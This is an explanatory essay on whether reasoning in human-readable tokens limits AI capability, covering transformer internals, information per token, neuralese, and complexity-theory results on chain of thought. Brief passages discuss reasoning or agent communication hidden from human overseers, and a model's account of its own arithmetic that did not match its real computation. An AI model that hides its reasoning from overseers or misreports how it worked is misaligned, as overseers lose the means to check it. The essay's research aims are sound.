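# Does reasoning in human-readable tokens limit what a superintelligent system can think?

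## What does it mean for a model to think in tokens?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one to the end, and repeats. The leading AI systems apply this ability to hard problems by writing out their working, sometimes at great length, before answering. Researchers call this working a *chain of thought*. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, credits it with most of the advances in AI reasoning of the previous two years.

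Some people in the field suspect that working in words holds AI systems back, perhaps enough to prevent them from ever becoming superintelligent. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, so a program that can only play Go does not qualify, even if it beats everyone. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, uses a slightly stricter standard and describes AIs "eclipsing all humans at all tasks". Both definitions describe what a system can do but don't specify what kind of thoughts it would need to do it.

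### One sum, step by step

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, completes a line almost identical to "36+59=".

First, a separate routine called the tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens*, which come from a fixed list of words, word fragments and single characters. The list for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had about 50,000 entries, according to Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*. In this example, the tokens might be 36, +, 59 and =. The model looks up each token in a table and gets back a vector, which is a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model. From then until the answer comes out, the calculation uses only numbers.

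The vectors go through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models use the same design for these layers, the transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture for large language models. Each token position keeps its own vector throughout the stack, and each layer adds the result of its computation to that vector. The running total at one position is the *residual stream*, and its value at a given layer is a *hidden state*, written h. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer updates h twice: h ← h + attention(h and all earlier positions), then h ← h + MLP(h).

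The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small neural network that works on one position at a time. *Attention* moves information between positions. The layer computes three shorter vectors from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The query is like a search term, the key like the label on a folder, and the value like the folder's contents. The layer multiplies the query at the current position with the key at that position and at every earlier one, turns the products into weights that add up to one, and blends the values in those proportions. It then adds the blend to the residual stream. In the sum, the position of the equals sign starts with only a vector for "=", and attention brings it information about the 36 and the 59.

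Lindsey and colleagues found that the model adds by running two calculations side by side, which looks little like school arithmetic. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a memorised fact about last digits, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. To see this, the researchers had to build a more legible stand-in for the model out of 30 million "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, and then check their account by interfering with the real model. In a list of journal citations, for instance, the same 6-plus-9 feature was helping to predict the year 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction became 1998. They got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so this sum is one of the cases where the method worked well.

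After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state at the equals sign into a score for every token in its list, then converts the scores into probabilities. The program then picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Here it picks 95. One run through all the layers, ending in these probabilities, is called a *forward pass*, and the model did the whole sum in one.

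To continue, the program adds 95 to the text and runs the layers again. This second pass starts from the table entry for 95, the same entry the model would use if a person had typed the number. The first layer does not receive the hidden state that produced 95, which included "near 92", "ends in 5" and any runner-up answers.

The model also keeps the keys and values that each layer computed for the earlier tokens in memory, in what engineers call the *KV cache*, and the new position can attend to them. Layer 20 at the new position can then draw on whatever the first 19 layers worked out at the equals sign. But only a token can carry the last layer's finished result back to layer 1. Otherwise, results move only up through the layers and forward through the text. A commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, points out that thinking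 nobody can read may span an entire chain of thought, but it has to stay shallow.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but they found no such procedure when they traced its computation. The model had learned to explain sums by imitating human explanations, which was separate from how it had learned to do them. So "thinking in tokens" is a loose phrase even for today's models, which do most of their computing in vectors and use tokens to carry some of the results from one pass to the next.

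### Why writing the steps down helps

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and each dependent step uses some of them, so a model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before the layers run out. Short chains fit in a single pass. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27 in one pass, computing the 9 internally as an intermediate result. It also takes one pass to get from Dallas to Texas to Austin when a sentence asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

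A model's *serial depth* is the number of steps that must happen one after another, and it depends on what one counts as a step. *13 Arguments* counts large operations and gives 470 for Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with five in each of its 94 layers. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count much smaller steps, simple operations on at most two numbers. They analysed four models from Google's open Gemma 3 family and calculated upper bounds of 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. A longer prompt hardly changes the count. For the smallest Gemma model, doubling the amount of text adds 8 operations.

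A pass also does many computations in parallel, so the limit matters only for tasks in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Tracing a program through ten thousand instructions is one such task, and planning many moves ahead is probably another.

A chain of thought gets round the limit. Once the model has written "4 + 5 = 9", the 9 enters the next pass at layer 1, and all the layers are available for the next step. A chain of 10,000 tokens gives the model 10,000 passes in a row. Hashim compares it to jotting down the working of a hard maths problem. The comparison is fair, but writing is the only way the model can carry a finished result back to its first layer, a constraint people mostly don't have.

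### Two arguments and four restrictions

The *bandwidth argument* is that when the program picks a token, it passes on only a small part of what the model has computed, because a hidden state is a vector of thousands of numbers and a token is one choice from a list. *AI 2027* compares the model to a person with short-term memory loss who must keep writing thoughts down to know what is going on, and who would think far better if they could remember them.

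The *concept argument* holds that a system that reasons in human language can think only what that language can express, so it is limited to concepts that humans can have and cannot become superintelligent. *13 Arguments* paraphrases a related but milder claim from the technologist Eric Drexler, that it would be odd if the best language for machines that can use rich vectors turned out to consist of tokens for "mouth noises".

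Reasoning in text restricts a model in four ways, which people often run together:

- The model passes on one symbol per step.
- The symbol comes from a finite vocabulary.
- People can read it.
- It stands for a human concept.

The bandwidth argument depends only on the restrictions to a single symbol and a finite list, while the concept argument depends only on the restriction to human concepts. Several experiments show that a system can have some of these restrictions without the others.

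The clearest case is a code of invented symbols. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) gave language models new tokens that meant nothing, with names like A, B and AE. In the first stage of training, the model saw a question, a worked solution in English, a string of the new tokens and then the answer. The researchers blocked attention from the answer to the English, so the solution could help only through the positions of the new tokens. They then trained the model to write such strings from the question alone, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward strings that led to good answers. In their example, the ordinary solution to a problem about a car driving from A to B and back takes eight steps of English and algebra. The new version has a line of letter codes followed by the same correct answer, 120 km. Across tests of mathematics, instruction-following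 and questions that require combining several facts, the models did about as well as with English working and used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens.

The model still produces one symbol at a time from a finite list, but no person can read the result. It is harder to say whether the symbols stand for human concepts. The model learned to use them from English solutions, so their meanings may have started close to ordinary ideas, but reinforcement learning could have changed them.

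A developer can also drop the single symbol but keep the vocabulary, by adding together the vectors for several tokens and feeding the model the sum. Or the developer can drop both, by feeding the hidden state itself back in as the next input, which is called a *continuous thought*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat continuous thoughts as unreadable in their calculation, but they note that the logit lens, an existing tool that converts a hidden state into the tokens it most resembles, might recover something from them. Similarly, the "near 92" in Claude's addition is an ordinary idea, even though it was never written down and people needed special tools to find it.

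Models can also use familiar words with unfamiliar meanings. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of ten AI agents played a guessing game with six objects that had no distinguishing features. Agents built on Qwen models began labelling the objects with words such as "red" and "green", though they had no information about colour. In a follow-up with 20 new groups, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time by the end, compared with 16% for agents from different groups. Someone who read the transcript without watching the game would misunderstand it. These meanings are still some way short of non-human concepts, since "the object this group calls red" is easy to grasp once someone explains it.

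The boundary of readable text is partly a matter of definition. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2026) proposes a standard based on how developers built the model. Tokens count as natural language if the model first learned them by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images, and if nobody has since added new tokens or changed the model to treat the old ones as a different kind of data. The invented symbols, summed vectors and continuous thoughts all fail this test. An English chain of thought still passes, even if further training has made it unreadable in practice. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a measure that people can apply before training starts.

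AI safety researchers care whether models reason in text because people can read it, and so have some chance of noticing when a model is reasoning towards something harmful.

### Where the word "neuralese" comes from

The unreadable alternative is usually called *neuralese*, though the term's meaning has changed. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) suggested it for messages between cooperating agents. In one of the paper's games, two simulated cars had to cross the same junction without colliding, though neither could see the other. The agents learned to coordinate by exchanging vectors of numbers. Nobody could tell from the vectors alone whether the agents were reporting their coordinates at every moment or only announcing when they entered and left the junction. To translate such messages, the paper treats a vector and an English phrase as having the same meaning if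 they lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. One can then build a dictionary by matching beliefs.

By 2025, people were using "neuralese" to describe processes within a single model. In *AI 2027*, "neuralese recurrence and memory" means that a model passes its residual stream back to its own early layers and stores its long-term memories as vectors. *13 Arguments* defines neuralese as "reasoning in long opaque chains of recurrence". Its threshold, adapted from a test by the researcher Fabien Roger, is 10,000 large operations in sequence without the information passing through tokens or some other form that people can understand. That is about twenty times the depth of a forward pass in Qwen3-235B. *Latent reasoning* is the neutral term for any reasoning that a model does in hidden states without writing it out, and neuralese in this sense is a long, unreadable stretch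 of it. *What is neuralese?*, a September 2026 post on the blog The Linchpin, identified no publicly available model that used it, though a dispute had just begun over whether OpenAI's Astra was a step towards it.

In December 2026, "neuralese" was again used to describe messages between AI agents. A Microsoft safety report applies the word, in Baronchelli's summary, to any AI reasoning or communication that is hidden from humans or unintelligible to them. *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) covers the accompanying warning from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, mostly as a story about agents talking to one another. Scribner notes that researchers have seen such exchanges in controlled experiments, but Smith did not specify which agents were beginning to communicate this way or how widespread it was.

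## How much information is lost when a hidden state becomes a token?

When a model reasons in text, tokens are the only way to send information from its late layers back to its early ones. *AI 2027* estimates that a token holds about as much information as a single 16-bit number, while the residual stream contains thousands of such numbers. By this estimate, a model that passed its residual stream directly back to the early layers could transmit "over 1,000 times more information".

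A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking one item from a list of n takes log2(n) such questions. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, log2(100,000) = 16.6 bits. Real vocabularies have about 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, or 15 to 18 bits per token, according to *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025). Enlarging the vocabulary is a poor way to raise this figure, because doubling the bits from 16.6 to about 33 means squaring the vocabulary size, from 100,000 tokens to ten billion.

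A hidden state in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. If each number is stored in 16 bits, the state can hold up to 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. Writing it out exactly at 16.6 bits per token would take about 3,950 tokens, so by this count the gap is roughly four times what *AI 2027* suggests.

### Room and contents

A hidden state with room for 65,536 bits may carry far less information because of noise and redundancy. If the layers that use it respond in the same way to 0.731 and 0.732, the digits that separate the two values carry no information. If two of its numbers always rise and fall together, the second adds nothing to the first. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, therefore count only the "reliable bits per dimension", and they warn that a vector can also carry accidental correlations unrelated to the problem.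 With one reliable bit per number, the hidden state above holds 4,096 bits.

A vector can almost certainly carry more information than a token, even if most of its theoretical capacity is unusable, but how much more is an open question. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives the condition for a vector to carry more as d_eff × log2(B) > log2(vocabulary size), where d_eff is the number of coordinates that carry useful information and B is the number of values a reader can tell apart in each. Seventeen coordinates that are each either on or off would carry 17 bits, which already exceeds the 16.6 bits of a token.

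Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much information a model can extract from one vector. They froze the model, put a single trainable vector in front of a text, and adjusted the vector's numbers until the model could use it to reproduce the text. With Llama-3.1-8B this worked for up to 1,568 tokens from a book, at 99% accuracy, and for 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. Token counts overstate how much the vector stores, because a language model can guess much of an English book unaided. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also calculated how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed, and found about 4,900 for the books and 4,500 for the random words. That is around 7% of the vector's capacity, but still nearly 300 tokens' worth of information.

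In the original experiment, the researchers supplied the correct preceding words at every step. When the model had to generate the text alone, it got only about 40% right, because a mistake in the first word or two derailed everything after it. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Progressive Cramming* but required perfect reproduction, and an average of 1,438 tokens, or 4,400 bits, still fitted.

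However, the vectors were of little use except for recitation. When given a vector along with the original text, the model did worse on multiple-choice questions than with the text alone, and its performance almost completely collapsed when it had to write out answers. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector steers the model through the text by brute force and doesn't supply information the model can use flexibly. So even the 7% probably overstates what such a vector could contribute to reasoning.

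In both experiments, an optimiser searched for a vector that would hold as much information as possible, so neither examined the hidden states a model produces in ordinary use. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to examining those states. It estimated their entropy, meaning how many bits their variation amounts to, over 262,144 text samples in a smaller Llama model. At each layer, the entropy rose with the amount of preceding text and then levelled off, as though the layer had a fixed capacity. Deeper layers held more and levelled off later.

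### The text already has the information

The claim that the model throws information away has a more basic problem. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that computation can't add information. If a process computes Y from X alone, then I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; X) for any Z, where I is the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another.

A model computes its hidden state from the text so far, using fixed weights. Sampling a token involves chance, but the text records the result. So the hidden state contains no information about the problem that isn't in the text, at least in this technical sense. The program discards the state but keeps the text, so anyone with the weights could recover the state by running the same text through the model again.

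In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that the text is also recoverable from the state. For a standard transformer with random starting weights and ordinary training, two different texts lead to different final hidden states with probability one. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two texts that shared a state. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a text from the hidden states at all its positions in one layer, by trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state.

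The proof treats the numbers as exact, which matters for long texts. A state with 65,536 bits can take at most 2^65,536 values, and there are more possible texts than that once they exceed about 3,950 tokens. A 10,000-token chain of thought can therefore hold more information than the hidden state.

Something does disappear at each step all the same, namely finished work. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) illustrates the difference with encryption. An encrypted letter contains everything that was in the original, but a reader without the key can't do anything with it, and decrypting it makes the information usable again. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a measure:

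I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V is the set of predictors an observer can run. H_V(Y) is the uncertainty about Y that remains with the best predictor in V, and H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains when the predictor also has X. The difference measures how much X helps that observer predict Y. Unlike ordinary information, this quantity can increase through computation. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is compatible with the theorem because processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any.

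While a model is working through a problem, information loss should be measured by what its next pass can work out from the text. If the last pass needed all 32 layers to reach a conclusion, the next pass can't repeat that work and also build on it, because it has only 32 layers too. The conclusion is therefore as useful to the next pass as a new fact, even though the text already implied it.

### What the cache keeps

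Much of this work remains in the KV cache. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 32 layers computes and stores 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers for every position. At 16 bits each, that makes 32 × 2,048 × 16 = 1,048,576 bits per position, which is 16 times the capacity of one hidden state and about 63,000 times that of a token. After a 10,000-token chain of thought, the cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes.

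Noise and redundancy reduce these numbers too, and the keys and values are condensed versions of the hidden states. A text-reasoning model still has plenty of memory of its earlier passes, but most of it is available only to the upper layers. *AI 2027*'s comparison with short-term memory loss is therefore misleading, as it partly acknowledges when its technical explanation mentions that attention gives later passes access to earlier results.

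### The way back to the first layer

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, write the limit on what a layer can read as a set. When the model computes layer ℓ at position t, the earlier states it can reach are

{(t′, ℓ′) : t′ < t, ℓ′ < ℓ}

that is, any earlier position, but only layers below the current one. They call the cached results "depth-frozen". A result from layer 20 stays in memory, but only layers 21 to 32 can ever use it. The output of the top layer never enters the cache, since there is no layer above it to read it.

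In a three-layer model, the paths over three tokens look like this. A, B and C are the outputs of layers 1, 2 and 3, and the brackets show what each layer at position 3 can read from the two earlier positions.

```
            position 1        position 2        position 3

output      token 2 ----+     token 3 ----+     token 4
               ^        |        ^        |        ^
layer 3        C1       |        C2       |        C3  (reads B1, B2)
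               ^        |        ^        |        ^
layer 2        B1       |        B2       |        B3  (reads A1, A2)
               ^        |        ^        |        ^
layer 1        A1       |        A2       |        A3  (reads tokens 1, 2)
               ^        |        ^        |        ^
input       token 1     +---> token 2     +---> token 3
```

Suppose the model reaches an important result at C1. No layer at position 2 or 3 can read C1, so the result can affect those positions only through token 2. The model turns C1 into probabilities, the program uses them to pick token 2, and all three layers at position 2 can then work on that token. C2 and C3 can read a result at B1 directly, but no layers remain after them to work on it further.

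Any path that avoids the tokens can only move up through the layers, so it passes through at most three of them, however long the text gets. Developers accept this restriction because it makes training fast. No layer has to wait for the top layer's output at the previous position, so developers can train on every position of a text at once.

The token loop does give the model new depth. Wang and colleagues note that passing the whole hidden state back would leave the maximum number of serial steps unchanged, at roughly the number of tokens times the number of layers. It would only increase how much information passes from one token's computation to the next. The valid objection is that whenever a model needs another pass through its layers to continue its work, it has to compress that work into 16.6 bits.

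Almost all of the information is lost when the program draws a token from the model's list of probabilities. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* also describes an earlier loss, when the hidden state becomes that list, but *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that the full list normally preserves the final hidden state up to a linear transformation, which a later layer could undo. If the model gives 55% to a word that begins one approach and 45% to a word that begins another, layer 1 of the next pass receives only the word that was drawn, as if the model had been certain. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), which proposes a way to send results from deeper layers back to earlier ones, cites this lost detail about the alternatives as a reason to pass on the final state along with the token.

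Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe an error they attribute to the restriction. A user told Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred had taken the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank. When the user asked what Fred should wear, the model gave advice for a river bank. The user then asked whether Fred was likely to find an ATM at this bank, and the model said this was highly likely.

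Their explanation draws on an experiment by Lepori and colleagues with Gemma2-9B, a smaller Google model. In its shallow layers, the hidden state for "bank" mixed the two meanings, and only the deep layers settled on the river. When the model processes later words, its shallow layers can use only the mixture, so they can start linking "bank" with "ATM" before the deeper layers supply the right meaning.

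This is good evidence that the restriction can cause mistakes in Gemma, but the Gemini conversation is a weaker example than it looks. Gemini's first answer included the words "river bank", so the correct meaning was already in the text available to layer 1, and the model still made a mistake. Mozer and colleagues also note that newer models are much less prone to this error.

### Whether the tokens keep what matters

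The usual defence of tokens is that the detail they discard is mostly worthless. *13 Arguments* suggests that the vocabulary may divide the space of hidden states into the bins we care about, making the differences within each bin superfluous. It adds that a narrow input might even help, because the early layers can specialise in processing text when they don't have to handle all the information accumulated by the final layers.

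This seems right for Claude's sum in the previous section. Once the model has 95, "near 92" and "ends in 5" are no longer useful. Reinforcement learning rewards chains of thought that lead to correct answers, so it can also train a model to write tokens that are useful for later steps, as a commenter on *13 Arguments* observes.

The post answers with Drexler's remark that it would be odd if tokens for mouth noises turned out best. That is only a plausibility argument, and even if it is right, tokens could still be nearly as good. A more concrete objection is that tokens also have to form readable sentences. Chen and colleagues point out that many tokens in a chain of thought are there for grammar and contribute nothing to the reasoning.

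*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) studied how compactly AI agents can keep notes on the current state of a task. It calculated that 110 to 281 bits of state fit into 7 to 17 tokens. In practice, the most compact English notes that the language model could read back reliably took about 20 tokens for each item in the state. A terser code took only about 10.5 tokens per item, but the model made more mistakes reading it. The 16.6 bits per token are therefore a maximum capacity, like the vector's figure, and since ordinary text leaves much of that capacity unused, a fair comparison would discount both figures.

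How much the loss matters therefore depends on the size of the result the model has to carry forward. A name or a number often fits into a token or two. Separate probabilities for ten hypotheses, each to the nearest percent, contain about 66 bits, which would take four tokens in a perfect code and perhaps forty in English. A sense of which of several hundred half-explored lines of proof looks most promising would take much longer to write out, if the model could put it into words at all.

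The strongest surviving version of the bandwidth argument concerns a model that has used most of its layers to reach a large, unsettled result and needs to keep working on it from layer 1. It must write the result out at length, recompute it from the cache, or continue with a summary. A model that fed the whole state back could avoid this, and Wang and colleagues have built such a model.

The same arithmetic also limits how many tokens a model would need to replace a hidden state. About 3,950 tokens would spell out any hidden state of this size exactly, and about 300 would hold as much information as Kuratov and colleagues could recover from a single vector. A text-reasoning model that had learned to write and read such a code would need hundreds or thousands of times more passes for those steps, which could easily make it impractical, but it could still carry the same result back to its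 first layer.

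## Is there anything that token-by-token reasoning cannot compute?

A text-reasoning model can make up for how little information each token carries by writing more tokens. Some problems might still be beyond it however much it writes, and others might take so many tokens that solving them would be impractical. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and other computing resources problems require, helps to tell these cases apart.

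The theory describes how fast the work needed for a task grows with n, the length of the input. One such task is finding out whether a map has a route from one place to another. The theory covers inputs of every length because a large enough model could memorise the answer to every input of one length.

### Three classes of problem

Researchers compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if any of them is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half of them are. A NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A circuit's size is the number of gates it has, which measures the total amount of work. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output, which measures how long the work takes, because gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time.

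- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input gets. The number of gates may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. One example is deciding whether most of n voters said yes, which takes a single MAJORITY gate.
- TC^k lets the depth grow as (log n)^k, where log n is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. For a million inputs, log n is about 20. An example in TC1 is reachability, the question of whether a map of one-way streets has a route from one place to another.
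- P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. An example is working out the output of a circuit from its wiring diagram and its inputs. A computer can go through the gates one by one, but nobody has found a much faster parallel method that works for every circuit.

Each class contains the ones before it. Most researchers believe that TC0 is much smaller than P, but as Kolaitis and Sengupta note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nobody has proved that the two differ. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson describes as a "warmup" to P ≠ NP in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The proofs don't settle whether TC0 and P differ, so most of the limits below assume that these classes are different.

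### What a single pass can do

A transformer that answers without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC0. The proof replaces each layer with a small circuit that does the same arithmetic. Attention averages numbers from up to n positions in the text, which takes MAJORITY gates but only a fixed depth of them. Since the model has a fixed number of layers, the combined circuit also has a fixed depth. The result assumes that the model stores each number in a small multiple of log n bits, which is enough to count the positions.

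Following a shell game is probably outside TC0. Suppose someone rearranges five cups n times, and the model has to report where each cup ended up. A person would update the arrangement after every move, but a model with 32 layers can't make a thousand updates in a row in one forward pass. If TC0 is as weak as researchers think, no parallel method with a fixed number of layers can replace those updates for every n.

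Trained models have shown a similar weakness. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 test of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on problems built from chains of simple text operations. Each added operation cut the model's success rate by a factor of two to three.

### How writing removes the limit

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that transformers writing polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in P. They can't solve any others, because an ordinary computer can run the transformer for that many tokens in polynomial time.

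Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers that reason token by token can solve every problem in P by building one that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the rules determine which symbol the machine writes in the current cell, which internal state it enters and whether the head moves left or right.

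The transformer has no tape, so it keeps a log instead. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. Leaving out the states, the first three tokens might be:

| Token | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | right |
| 2 | 0 | right |
| 3 | 1 | left |

To write token 4, the model has to work out which symbol is under the head. It uses attention to add up the moves, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is one cell to the right of where it started. It uses attention again to find the most recent step at that cell, which was step 2, when the machine wrote a 0. The model then looks up the rule for reading a 0 in the current state and writes the result as token 4.

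Imitating t steps of the machine therefore takes about t tokens. Leaving out some logarithmic factors, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

where TIME(t) is the set of problems a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) is the set a transformer can solve with t written tokens.

Their construction uses an idealised form of attention, which splits its weight equally among the best matches and ignores everything else, and a slightly modified way of rescaling the vectors. Later proofs make weaker assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 result that transformers with ordinary attention can imitate any Turing machine if the chain of thought can be as long as necessary. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that T written tokens let a transformer imitate any circuit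 with T gates, even if it stores every number in a fixed number of bits. The model's vectors still have to get longer as log n grows, and each input length may need its own model.

In these proofs, the model writes one token at a time from a fixed list. The bandwidth argument relies on these two restrictions, but the proofs show that neither limits what a model can compute. The tokens don't have to be words, however, so the proofs don't show whether human language can express every thought.

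Latent reasoning can't solve problems outside P in polynomial time either. A latent-reasoning model is also a program running on a computer, so a text-reasoning transformer could reproduce its results, if necessary by working through the arithmetic one operation at a time. Reproducing a single latent step this way could take billions of tokens, since one pass through Llama-3.1-8B involves roughly 8 billion multiplications. The bandwidth argument can therefore be right only about how much computation text reasoning needs, and the useful comparison is with the most efficient method available to text, which may take far fewer tokens than this one.

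### One search, done both ways

Reachability shows where a difference in cost could come from. In this graph, the arrows are one-way streets:

```
          +---> A ---> D <--- U
          |
    S ----+---> B ---> E
          |
          +---> C ---> F ---> T
```

A model has to decide which of two nodes, T and U, is reachable from S. If it reasons in text, it might write A and D, reach a dead end, go back and write B and E, go back again, and finally write C, F and T. It would then have written seven nodes after S, not counting any words in between.

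Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, designed a two-layer transformer that follows all three branches at once with continuous thoughts, the hidden states that a model feeds back in place of tokens. Every node has its own vector, u, and these vectors are at right angles to each other. After c steps, the continuous thought is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × (the sum of u_v over all nodes v in V_c)

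where V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of S, and |V_c| is the number of nodes in it. In this example the thoughts are:

| Thought | Nodes it contains | Weight of each node |
|---|---|---|
| t_0 | S | 1 |
| t_1 | S, A, B, C | 0.50 |
| t_2 | S, A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.38 |
| t_3 | S, A, B, C, D, E, F, T | 0.35 |

Zhu and colleagues call this ordinary vector sum a superposition, by analogy with quantum mechanics. The first layer gives each arrow in the prompt the vectors of the two nodes it connects. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every arrow that starts from a node it contains, and adds the node at the other end. The MLP then removes faint traces of unrelated nodes and makes the remaining weights equal. To answer, the model takes the dot product of the last thought with the vectors for T and U. It gets 0.35 for T and 0 for U, so it picks T.

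This method generally takes about D steps, where D is the graph's diameter, the largest number of arrows on the shortest route between any two connected nodes. The best proven bound for text is on the order of n² tokens for a graph with n nodes. For a graph with 1,000 nodes and a diameter of 10, the method takes about 10 continuous thoughts, while the bound for text is roughly a million tokens.

The real difference is probably much smaller. The n² bound comes from imitating a Turing machine, which wastes many steps moving along its tape, and Merrill and Sabharwal think fewer tokens might be enough. Zhu and colleagues didn't prove that text needs more steps than vectors and leave that to future work. One can also estimate the gap from the amount of information each step must record. Specifying any set of nodes in a 1,000-node graph takes 1,000 bits, or about 60 tokens in a perfect code at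 16.6 bits each. Ten rounds of search would then take about 600 tokens, if a model could learn to write and read such a code.

The advantage also depends on the shape of the graph. If the nodes form a single line, there is only one branch, and the continuous thoughts have to follow it one node at a time, as text does.

Each vector in this construction has more than three times as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens, because every token needs its own direction and the vector has separate sections for the two ends of an arrow. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that would be over 300,000 numbers, compared with 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues point out that directions only nearly at right angles would need fewer numbers. Whether trained models search this way is an experimental question, which the next section covers.

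### Why vectors can save steps

In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) found that latent reasoning can take fewer steps than text reasoning when parts of a computation can be done at the same time. They describe a computation as a network of small operations, each using the results of earlier ones. A text-reasoning model can complete it with a number of tokens proportional to the number of operations. With latent reasoning, the number of steps is proportional to the network's depth, because a hidden state can hold the results of many operations. In a knockout tournament with 1,024 players, text reasoning would be like playing the 1,023 matches one at a time, while latent reasoning would be like playing all the matches in a round at once and finishing in ten rounds.

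Performing operations in parallel takes a bigger model. Playing the first round all at once requires 512 referees, while playing one match at a time requires one. In Xu and Sato's proof, the text-reasoning model needs enough parameters for a single operation, but the latent-reasoning model needs enough for every operation in the network.

Xu and Sato also proved a limit on short chains of text. With (log n)^k steps, latent reasoning can solve exactly the problems in TC^k. Text reasoning with the same number of tokens can solve only problems in TC^(k−1), which most researchers believe is a smaller class. Latent reasoning here includes both continuous thoughts and looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before each token.

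The proof works because each token carries little information. Suppose the input has 1,000 tokens, so log n is about 10, and the model writes ten symbols from a list of two. Only 1,024 chains are possible. A circuit can check them all in parallel, reject any chain that contains a symbol the model wouldn't have written at that point, and keep the one that remains. The circuit's depth stays fixed, so a model that writes ten symbols still can't compute anything outside TC0. For a chain of 100 symbols, the circuit can process ten blocks of ten, one after another. The method fails for vectors because there are far too many possible vectors to check.

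The circuit also becomes impractical with a real vocabulary, because there are 10^50 chains of ten tokens from a list of 100,000. This still counts as polynomial in theory, since it is n to the power 16.6, but nobody could build the circuit. Ten real tokens may therefore be much more useful than the theorem suggests.

To see how this works out in practice, Xu and Sato trained small looped transformers and text-reasoning models on four tasks. Some of the results were:

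| Task | Looped transformer | Text reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 rearrangements | 100% with 6 loops | 0.8% with 16 steps, 100% with 32 |
| Reachability with 32 nodes | 99.0% with 6 loops | 88.2% with 32 steps, 100% with 64 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% with 4 loops | 48.2% with 32 steps, 82.5% with 64 |
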